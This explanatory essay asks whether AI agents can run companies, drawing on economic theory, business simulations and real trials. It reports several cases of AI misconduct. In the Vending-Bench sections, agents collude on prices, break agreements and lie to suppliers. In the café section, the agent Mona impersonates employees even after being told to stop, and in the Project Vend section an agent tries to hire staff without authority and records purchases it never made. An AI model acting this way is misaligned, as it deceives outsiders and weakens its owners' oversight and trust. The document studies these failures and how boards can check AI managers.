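Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because deals have costs. Somebody has to find out the prices, negotiate and draw up the contracts. In principle, a battery maker could buy every component and every hour of work in a separate deal, with no managers, but it would face these costs each time. An employment contract replaces many deals with one. The employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for a wage, and the employer decides on the details later, which suits work that nobody can specify in advance.

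An agent that negotiates with suppliers under a fixed budget is making the kind of deals that Coase contrasted with management. To manage in his sense, it would need the right to decide what contracts leave open, such as which engineers should move to another project, and the engineers would have to follow its instructions.

An AI system running a large company would also need to know a great deal about what is happening in it. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central planning of a national economy, but a head office has a similar problem. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as which machine is idle or which ship is leaving half empty. Hayek argued that this knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter to the decision. The planner therefore has to leave many decisions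 to the "man on the spot".

Language models weaken part of this argument. A head office that once received only a monthly total can now have an AI read every maintenance log and email behind that total. But someone has to record that a machine is idle, and a supervisor who expects to lose the machine may choose not to. An AI running the company would need people to keep telling it what they know, or it would have to let them make the decisions that depend on that knowledge.

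### Proposing, approving and rubber-stamping

Large companies also divide up each major decision. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) identifies four steps: proposing a decision, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the results. Executives usually propose decisions and carry them out, while the board approves and monitors the important ones. Shareholders keep a vote on a few matters, such as board membership and mergers.

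Fama and Jensen argue that companies need this separation when decision-makers don't bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions. The owner of a corner shop can do all four steps because a bad decision costs the owner money. A hired executive might spend shareholders' money on projects that mainly benefit the executive.

An AI chief executive with no shares, salary or savings would bear none of the losses, so on this argument it should not approve its own proposals. Like Altman at OpenAI, it would run the company subject to the board's approval unless it also gained the board's powers. Fama and Jensen expected companies that combined all four steps in one hired manager to lose out to competitors. Their evidence was that corporations, large partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits all have some kind of board. This is suggestive, but all of those organisations had human managers.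 In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the next 15 years, many companies have no people in management but still have a human board.

A board can keep the right to approve decisions but lose control over them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A superior who knows much less than a subordinate will usually approve what the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse, so the subordinate has the real authority. This happens more often when the superior has too much to oversee or too little time.

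Their model shows why a better AI would make it more likely. Let B be the profit from the project that is best for the owners, and E the probability that the board learns enough to pick that project itself. Let e be the probability that the chief executive finds a project worth proposing, and α the average share of B that the chief executive's favourite project would earn. Before subtracting the cost of the board's own investigations, the expected profit is

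E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

A small increase in E therefore adds profit at a rate of (1 − αe)B. If a human chief executive has an e of 0.5 and an α of 0.8, the rate is 0.6B. If an AI has an e of 1 and an α of 0.95, it is 0.05B. Checking the AI is then worth a twelfth as much as checking the human, so a board that values its time will do much less of it.

In this simple version of the model, the board is right to relax, because the chief executive's favourite project never loses the owners money. Real boards must also guard against the rare proposal that would ruin the company. An AI that had earned the board's trust with a thousand sound proposals could have real authority over the next one, even though it was formally still an operator under approval.

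### Closing a profitable factory

Suppose a manufacturer has an old factory that earns $20 million a year and an idea for a new product that lenders won't finance. Closing the factory and selling the site and machines would raise $120 million. Severance pay and clean-up would cost $40 million, leaving $80 million, just enough to launch the product.

The analysis is the part an AI agent could most easily take over. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $20 million a year forever is worth $200 million today. If the product has a 40 percent chance of being worth $800 million and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is $320 million. Closing the factory is better by $120 million on average, and remains better as long as the chance of success is above 25 percent. The 40 percent estimate is the weak point, because nobody has sold the product before.

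Even if the figure is right, the company has a 60 percent chance of ending up with neither a factory nor a successful product. A pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies could accept that risk. A family with all its money in this one might reasonably refuse, and some owners would give up $120 million to keep 600 people in work. The calculation can't determine which aim should come first. An AI could apply the owners' priorities, but an AI with organisational control would set the priorities itself.

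Somebody then has to commit the money. An agent with access to the company's bank account can make a payment, but the buyer of the site needs to know that the company will stand by the sale. If the board can still cancel the sale, the board has the final say. Reversing the decision becomes expensive once the machines are gone.

The people affected will want to negotiate. Workers can strike, or leave before the last orders are finished, and customers may want a year's supply of parts. The workers also know things that bear on the decision, such as whether some of the machines could make the new product. Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates may hold back such information when their aims differ sharply from those of a superior who can overrule them. They also suggest that owners often leave layoffs to managers because workers can expect less harsh treatment from a manager whose aims lie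 between the owners' and their own. This gives workers more reason to join the company and show initiative. An AI that followed the owners' aims perfectly would lose that advantage.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the company's results. BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* describes a hypothetical AI chief executive "being responsible for the firm's success". A human executive whose product fails can lose a job, a bonus and a reputation, and directors also have legal duties. Fama and Jensen think outside directors protect shareholders partly because a failure would hurt the directors' careers. An AI could explain its reasons, perhaps more fully than a person would, and the owners could switch it off. But it would have no career or savings that they could threaten beforehand.

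### A hundred steps at 99 percent

Closing the factory and launching the product would take hundreds of linked steps. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent

If checks catch and correct nine errors in ten, the failure rate falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Checking this good therefore helps as much as making the AI ten times as reliable. A chain of 1,000 steps would have the same 90 percent chance only if no more than about one step in 9,500 had an uncorrected error.

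Errors in a company often share a cause, though. If an AI misunderstands a tax rule, it may get every invoice wrong. Suppose copies of one AI run 100 factories, and each has a 1 percent chance of a disastrous mistake this year. If the mistakes are independent, the company loses one factory on average. If they all come from the same flaw, it has a 99 percent chance of losing none and a 1 percent chance of losing all 100. The average loss is the same, but the company could realistically go bankrupt only in the second case.

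Checks are also weaker when the checker is a copy of the AI that did the work, because it will tend to miss the same errors. If it catches half of the errors instead of nine in ten, the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error falls from 90 percent to about 61 percent.

The arithmetic also treats every error as fatal. Most aren't, since a company can apologise for a late delivery or reissue a wrong invoice. In that respect 37 percent is too pessimistic. But a few errors, like signing a lease it can't afford, can bankrupt the company, so it should check most carefully the steps it can't undo.

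### A company run by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI managers would have advantages no human manager could match. He is writing about future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and is only "25% sure" that he has roughly described how such firms would work. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer, then pass everything they learned to a central "mega-Sundar". Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central AI, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions. A company could also copy a successful team, or its whole way of working, as easily as it copies software.

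This is a strong reply to Hayek. If the "man on the spot" is a copy of the central AI, it has no reason to hide the idle machine, and it can report everything it sees instead of a statistic. One mind could also notice that two departments' plans conflict before either spends any money. But the reply works only where the copies can observe what matters, and they would still depend on customers, suppliers and any remaining human staff for much of that information. Those staff might also show less initiative, since in Aghion and Tirole's model people put less effort into finding projects when a well-informed boss is likely to overrule them.

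Patel uses Coase to argue that companies would grow, because AI copies could coordinate easily. Coase thought the telephone and telegraph would tend to enlarge firms, and that firms could grow larger if their managers made fewer mistakes. But he added in a footnote that an invention can also make it cheaper to use the market. If the telephone lowered the cost of dealing with other firms more than the cost of managing one, firms would shrink. AI agents could likewise make it cheap to compare suppliers and negotiate contracts, so a small company could pay others to do what a large one does itself. Although Patel predicts larger companies, he doesn't expect one to take over the economy, because internal plans need the outside test of profit and loss.

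Copying managers does less to solve the problem Fama and Jensen raised. It could stop managers from working against one another, but the shareholders would still have to trust all of them at once. Patel concedes in a note that this problem would get worse, because the AIs would know everything about the company while the shareholders knew "roughly nothing". Boards today learn a lot from managers who compete with one another and report on one another's work. Thirty thousand copies of one manager would provide fewer independent opinions. The company could have different AI models check one another, but it would lose some of the unity that Patel sees as an advantage.

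According to Aghion and Tirole, the gap in knowledge that he describes also leads superiors to rubber-stamp proposals. An AI could therefore come to run a large company without any vote to put it in charge. The board's approval rate wouldn't show whether this had happened, because directors might approve every proposal after careful study or without understanding any of them. A company could test this by having outside experts slip a few deliberately flawed proposals in among the AI's and counting how many the directors reject.

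## How do AI agents fare when they run a simulated company?

Testing whether an AI can manage a real company is slow and risky, so researchers mostly use simulated companies. In the most detailed simulation, the two best models each turned $1 million into more than $11 million in its best attempt, but neither did so reliably. In the only test where experienced people played by the same rules as the agents, the people did much better, although that test didn't include the newest models.

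### Turning management into a score

A business simulation is a program that calculates how customers, suppliers and competitors respond to a manager's decisions. The agent might set a price or order stock. The program then advances by a day, a week or a month, and the agent sees the results and decides again. The final score usually depends on how much money the company has.

Part of the difficulty is that the agent can't see what customers want. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a simulation from Princeton University, each customer has a private budget and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. The customer subscribes only if the product is at least that good. The agent has to work out these limits from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. The average number of potential new customers per day in each group is roughly

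reputation × unsold share of the market × outside conditions × (advertising × yield of the channel + word of mouth)

Outside conditions include the season and the state of the economy. The agent has to discover the yields, which differ from group to group. Because the factors multiply, if a company's reputation halves, the same advertising brings in half as many potential customers.

Delays make it harder for an agent to tell whether its decisions worked. Suppose it stops spending $6,000 a day on improving the product. After a week it has saved $42,000, and few customers have left, because they decide whether to cancel only when their monthly bill is due. Then a competitor improves its product, customers expect more, and the company loses them over the following months. An agent that judged the cut by the first week's balance would think it had worked. But the agent can't simply invest and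 wait, because the run ends if its cash falls below zero.

### Five hundred days at NovaMind

The agent in CEO-Bench runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 days. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, paying for research and negotiating with large customers. It also has a database of 19 tables, including orders, payments and support requests. Chen's team ran 16 models three times each.

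| Model | Runs that went bankrupt | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GLM 5.2, GPT-5.5 | 1 or 2 of 3 | $33,000 to $71,000 |
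| GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Only three models ended even their best run with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs failed at around day 190. GPT-5.5 held $6.6 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

The top result may not be entirely Fable 5's work. According to the *CEO-Bench* (2026) project page, one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused a request, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over after a refusal in the other two. That note dates from June, and the later results may include new runs.

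In Fable 5's best run, its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as it paid for advertising, product development and computing capacity. It then kept a fairly small customer base, mostly from one group of individual users, and spent 88 percent of its development money on improvements for particular groups. This suited the simulator, in which competitors copy general improvements faster than targeted ones. When they catch up with a general improvement, customers' expectations can rise by 20 to 50 percent of what the company has gained. The agent was still revising its plans in the last weeks. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast its cash under different rates of customer loss, and the middle forecast was within 0.3 percent of the final balance.

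Claude Opus 4.7 became cautious early and repeatedly chose to cut spending, wait and protect its cash. Its best run lost 93 percent of the starting money. NovaMind's competitors keep raising customers' expectations, so the company gradually loses income if it stops investing. Grok 4.20 failed much faster, after 36 days on average. It put less of its advertising into each group's best channel than it would have by choosing at random.

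GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 succeeded, but in their best runs both built up a large customer base early and later let it fall to zero, in Sol's case by day 420. This can be a sensible way to win because only cash counts towards the score, but few real owners would want to be left with cash and no customers.

A simple program with no language model beat every agent, finishing with $15.8 million. It charged fixed prices, spent about $6,000 a day on developing the product for one customer group and $750 a day on advertising to it, and adjusted its computing capacity to demand. The comparison is unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues chose this program as the best of 24 versions on the same sequence of chance events that the agents faced. The program could also look up the best advertising channel, which the agents had to discover. Still, its success shows that steady spending on one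 group was enough to make a lot of money without elaborate analysis.

Chen and colleagues also loosely estimate that a perfect manager could reach about $2.2 billion, based on winning and keeping customers in all 26 groups. Nobody has shown a strategy that comes close. The paper reports no human scores, so it is unclear how $12.6 million compares with what human managers would achieve.

The team then cut the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models it tested made a profit. This may be a poor measure of their skill, since growth costs money immediately and customers pay monthly. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both earned less and took fewer steps per simulated day when they worked through Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own programs for coding agents, than when they used the team's simpler set-up.

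There appear to be no published CEO-Bench scores for later models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Keeping a lender alive for 11 years

The best comparison with people comes from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulation called EnterpriseArena. The agent acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. It must keep the company's cash at or above zero for 132 months.

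Each month the agent can close the books, try to raise money, or do nothing. Closing the books produces accurate accounts. Otherwise the agent relies on the current cash balance and on records that may be incomplete or out of date. Money takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that asks only when it is nearly broke may go bankrupt while it waits. Economic conditions, such as interest rates and growth, follow real history with the dates disguised, and they turn bad after about month 40.

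Han's team tested eleven models and reports that 16 percent of the runs survived. This figure seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs. With Gemini included, the average survival rate is 19 percent. Five of the models, including GPT-5.4, never survived.

Two finance professionals, one with more than eight years' experience and the other with more than 14, played the same simulation, and both survived. Their companies ended with an average value of $152 million, calculated mainly from revenue and cash. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived four of its five runs and averaged $79 million. Two people are a small sample, but two players with the average model's chance of survival would both survive only about 4 percent of the time.

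The professionals built up cash in the first 20 months, while money was easy to raise, so they had reserves when conditions worsened. They also closed the books in 94 percent of months. GPT-5.4 studied the company at the start and then did nothing in 99 percent of months until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B used its forecasting tools throughout but never closed the books, and put off raising money until it was nearly too late.

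Han and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3.5-9B beat the 397B version, which has more than 40 times as many parameters. The larger model survived one run in five, and two equally good models would differ by at least as much as these two did about 20% of the time, so the result gives little reason to think that smaller models make better finance chiefs.

### Amusement parks and practice

Skyfall AI, the start-up that wants to buy a small business and let its AI run much of it, has built its own test, *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025). An agent builds rides and shops on a grid, sets prices, hires staff and manages stock. The easier version lasts 50 days. The harder one lasts 100 and requires the agent to research better rides before it can build them. The score is the park's final value.

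The best model, GPT-5, reached 8.8 percent of the human score in the easier version and 4.4 percent in the harder one. These numbers exaggerate the gap because the human scores came from an online leaderboard where people could share strategies and retry the same park as often as they liked, while the agents had only the manual and a record of their last five moves. Nobody measured how well people do on a first attempt under the agents' conditions.

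Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did nothing in more than 40 percent of their turns in the harder version. Models other than GPT-5 often researched a roller coaster they couldn't afford, and in 13 of 14 such runs they never built it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also gave the agents 100 days to practise and take notes. GPT-5's average in the harder version rose to 6.5 percent, but most of the other scores stayed about the same or fell. In many of their notes, the agents repeated the manual or mistook a chance result for a general rule.

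### Vending machines and broken promises

Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, involves a much smaller business but a long series of decisions. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The current version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other AI agent tests listed on a slide from an Andon Labs talk (AI Engineer, 2026).

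Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. By August, Claude Opus 5 had the top average, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates, from a calculation rather than a human player's score, that a good human strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 5 made roughly 18 percent of that.

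In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. In July, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and could win it customers from every rival that kept to the agreement.

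Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Sol had undercut its own price floor, but one contest isn't enough to tell whether dishonesty helps agents make more money.

Newer models have not consistently behaved better. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models but also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other, internal Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs.

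The test may encourage price-fixing. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agents' instructions emphasise maximising profit, and the final balance is the only score. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in many countries, and a real company could face fines far larger than the extra profit, but the simulator doesn't deduct any fines from the balance.

### Too timid with the budget

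A separate benchmark, also named CEO-Bench, tests one of the decisions that the head of a large company has to make. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model decides how much money to move between a company's business units. It is given conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom knows something the others don't. Some of the 13 scenarios continue from earlier decisions at the same company.

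The five models produced plans that obeyed the rules in 60 of 65 cases. The most common fault, in 21 cases, was moving too little money. In one scenario, a promising unit needed investment but the company had only about eight months of cash left. The two best-scoring plans moved 12 and 14 percent of the budget, while Qwen-Plus and Nemotron moved only 7 and 6 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the head of marketing almost completely and moved 21 percent, which was more than the finance chief's debt limits allowed and more than the unit could absorb.

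In another scenario, the market for a growing unit had just shrunk by 35 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3 percent, apparently because it treated the company's earlier investment as a commitment, and scored 35 points. Qwen-Plus moved 22 percent and scored 88.

The evidence for a general bias towards caution is weak. The models were mostly small or old, and each tried each scenario only once. Dai and colleagues also decided in advance how bold a plan each situation called for, based partly on research showing that companies that move more capital between units create more value. That research doesn't prove that a bolder plan would have worked in any of these cases. No human executives took the test, so they might be just as cautious.

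### The five tests compared

| Test | Length | Decisions allowed | Human comparison | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench (Princeton) | 500 days | Prices, advertising, product, support, sales to large customers | None | $12.6 million from $1 million |
| EnterpriseArena | 132 months | Close the books, raise money or do nothing | Two professionals averaged $152 million | $79 million average |
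| Mini Amusement Parks | 50 or 100 days | Building, prices, staff, stock, research | Leaderboard players with unlimited retries | 8.8% (easier) and 6.5% (harder, after practice) of the human score |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One year | Stock, prices, dealings with suppliers | Estimate of $63,000 | $11,182 average from $500 |
| Reallocation benchmark | 13 scenarios | Money moved between business units | None | 74 points |

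The most frequent failure is inaction. GPT-5.4 let its lender run out of money, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left their parks alone for days at a time, and Opus 4.7 tried to save NovaMind by spending less. Agents also often prepare poorly for an economic downturn or the cost of building a new ride.

Newer models have largely overcome some basic problems. The best ones can work through thousands of steps without losing track of the business, and at NovaMind, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were much better than weaker models at predicting their cash four weeks ahead. Newer models also invest more readily. The change is clearest in Princeton's test because successive models ran the same simulation. The best final balance rose from $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $12.6 million with Fable 5, and from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol.

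However, the number of bankruptcies didn't fall, which matters because a real company can't pick the best of three runs. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each went bankrupt in one run out of three, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in two out of three. Three runs are too few to measure a failure rate precisely, but these results give no sign that the newer models are less likely to go bankrupt.

### Would the results carry over to a real company?

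A model's results in one simulated company don't carry over well to another. GPT-5.4 went bankrupt every time in EnterpriseArena but averaged $6,144 on Vending-Bench 2. Fable 5 made the most money at NovaMind but averaged only about $5,700 with a vending machine, less than Opus 4.6 had made months earlier. A high score is weak evidence that a model could run a different business, and even weaker evidence that it could run a large one.

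The simulators also leave out much of what managers do. NovaMind has no employees to recruit, persuade or dismiss, while real executives spend most of their time with other people. The quality of its product is a number that goes up when the agent spends money, so the agent never has to think of something people would want to buy. Chen and colleagues also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising. EnterpriseArena has no board to convince. The timing and size of events can surprise the agents, but a kind of event, such as a law banning the company's main product, can happen only if a programmer has included it.

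In other respects, the simulations may be harder than real work. At NovaMind, the researchers wiped the agent's working memory every week, apart from a file of its own notes. An agent in a real company could have better records, an accountant to warn it about cash, and a board to block its worst ideas. It could also raise money after a bad year and use specialised software. In Mini Amusement Parks, a simple rule for where to put new buildings raised the scores of all three models tested with it. But the poor results with Claude Code and Codex suggest that the software has to suit the job.

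An agent in a real company could also try out decisions in a simulation before acting. Aroca-Ouellette's team tested this with GPT-5 Nano, a small model. When it could look four moves ahead in an exact copy of the amusement park, its average score in the easier version rose from 0.29 to 0.96 percent of the human score. When a language model predicted the results instead, the score fell to 0.06 percent. No real company has an exact copy of its market, so the benefit would depend on how accurately the AI could predict what customers and competitors would do.

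## How do AI agents fare when they run a real business?

AI agents have run small real businesses for months at a time, usually at a loss and always with people ready to step in. The best financial results so far come from office vending machines and one small online business. Neither a shop nor a café with human staff has made a profit.

### An office shop that gave away its stock

Project Vend, a joint experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, began in spring 2025 with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

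The shop lost money, largely because Claudius was too accommodating to its customers. Anthropic reports that Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees. When one employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

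Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which weeks with a loss became rare and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London by December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item, but it still had to ask a person before buying anything.

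Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the shop could keep its promises. People designed this procedure, so the improvement is only partly evidence that the newer models were better managers.

A second agent, appointed as Claudius's chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

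People also had to protect the agents from customers. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had a machine in their newsroom, talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

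By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that remark and a test in which another Andon agent did poorly. About 25 Fortune journalists asked the agent to buy supplies for a conference, and it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything in a rush the night before. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the machine at Anthropic was still running and that OpenAI and xAI also had Andon machines in their offices. Petersson may be right about the machines, but he sells the technology, and nobody appears to have tested how well a person would run one under the same conditions.

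### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 on a three-year lease. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired two full-time workers. It follows events through security cameras, email and a phone line. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the staff greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

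Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months after the opening, an SFGate reporter found no customers in the shop on a sunny afternoon, and the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI. If the balance kept falling by $8,000 a month, the average so far, the money would run out around the end of April 2027, though some of the early spending must have gone on one-time purchases of stock and fittings.

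The division of work is also less clear than "run by AI" suggests. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted on Slashdot, one clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, but it repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to pick it up. He sometimes ignores its instructions because following them would leave the shop floor unattended. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" because it is flexible when staff need time off.

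In August, newspapers reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) gives a fuller account. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging training. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The prompt, the approval and the dismissal would therefore all count as interventions. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

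Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. The company does have a product to advertise, since in September it announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company, and opened a waiting list for early users. But a company seeking publicity would have a reason to hide the shop's failures, whereas Andon Labs shows the shop's sales on screens to anyone who walks in.

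### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of more than $21,000. Its manager is an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona applied for permits, negotiated with suppliers, ordered stock, and recruited two baristas through online advertisements and phone interviews. The baristas make and serve the coffee, and Andon Labs is their legal employer, as it is for the workers in San Francisco.

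The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. One customer paid $952 in a deal with Mona for 300 free-coffee vouchers to give away, and a start-up paid $317 in another to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it, and a café with an ordinary manager might not have attracted either.

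*Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that by early May the café's sales had passed $5,700 but less than $5,000 of its budget was left. A $13,000 deposit may account for much of the drop in the budget. The later sales figures are a worse sign. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in. If each customer spends 80 kronor, ten sales bring in about a quarter of the café's average daily sales in its first two weeks.

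Many of Mona's mistakes came from not knowing what the kitchen was like. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where staff said they would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Other mistakes came from poor organisation. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off.

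Mona's most serious fault was dishonesty. It signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name because it expected officials to answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it used another employee's name. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, objects that experiments like this waste the time of outsiders who never agreed to take part. That time doesn't appear in the café's accounts.

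Even so, Mona opened, staffed and supplied the café within weeks, and it passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. An agent can evidently do most of the administrative work of a small café. Mona has not found enough customers, which is also the usual problem for people who open cafés.

### Steve-001 and its three businesses

In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced that it wanted to buy a small company for its AI to run. By November it had bought three, all of them digital businesses that don't need people for physical work such as stocking shelves. Skyfall calls its system Steve-001 and describes it as the first AI chief executive. In its November announcement, the company said Steve-001 had run two of the businesses for a little over two months and the third for a week.

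Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at the first business rose by 127.7 percent. Revenue at the second was still 3 percent below its level at purchase. In its announcement, Skyfall said only that revenue there had "stabilized" after five years of decline and that new customers were arriving. The third business was too new to judge. Skyfall has not named the businesses or given their revenue in dollars. Revenue growth alone also doesn't show whether any of them makes a profit.

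Steve is a group of specialist agents that plan with a simulation of the business. The simulation is a program, built from the company's records, that links customers, product use, revenue and costs. Before spending on advertising, for instance, Steve can estimate whether a cheap campaign that brings many visitors would produce fewer sales than a more expensive one aimed at likely buyers. Steve records a forecast with each proposal, compares the forecast with the result, and changes the simulation if the forecast was wrong.

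The growth agent, which handles marketing, assigned a routine website update to the engineering agent, which assigned it straight back. One of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Each agent thought the job belonged to the other, so handing it over was reasonable, but the task could have gone back and forth forever. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent decides who does what when two agents disagree.

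Human departments also pass work back and forth, and companies have managers partly to stop it. The repair is a good sign because Steve changed the procedure as well as finishing the update. But a coordinating agent can solve such a problem only if some agent has the necessary access, or if it can get a person to grant that access.

The owner sets the goals, makes the most important decisions and chooses which powers the agents have. Before each action, a separate program checks the action's type, cost and effect on customers against the owner's rules. Depending on the result, Steve can go ahead, go ahead but tell the owner, wait for approval, or not act. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones.

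That makes Steve an operator working under approval, despite its title. People also have more to do than Skyfall planned in July, when it expected them only to sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups. It said in July that it had 25 researchers, which is a lot of expert help for three very small companies.

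### What can two months show?

Even without a comparison group, a short trial with one or two businesses is enough to show that an agent can hire a barista or that it might impersonate a colleague. It is much weaker evidence that the agent caused a rise in sales, or that the rise will last.

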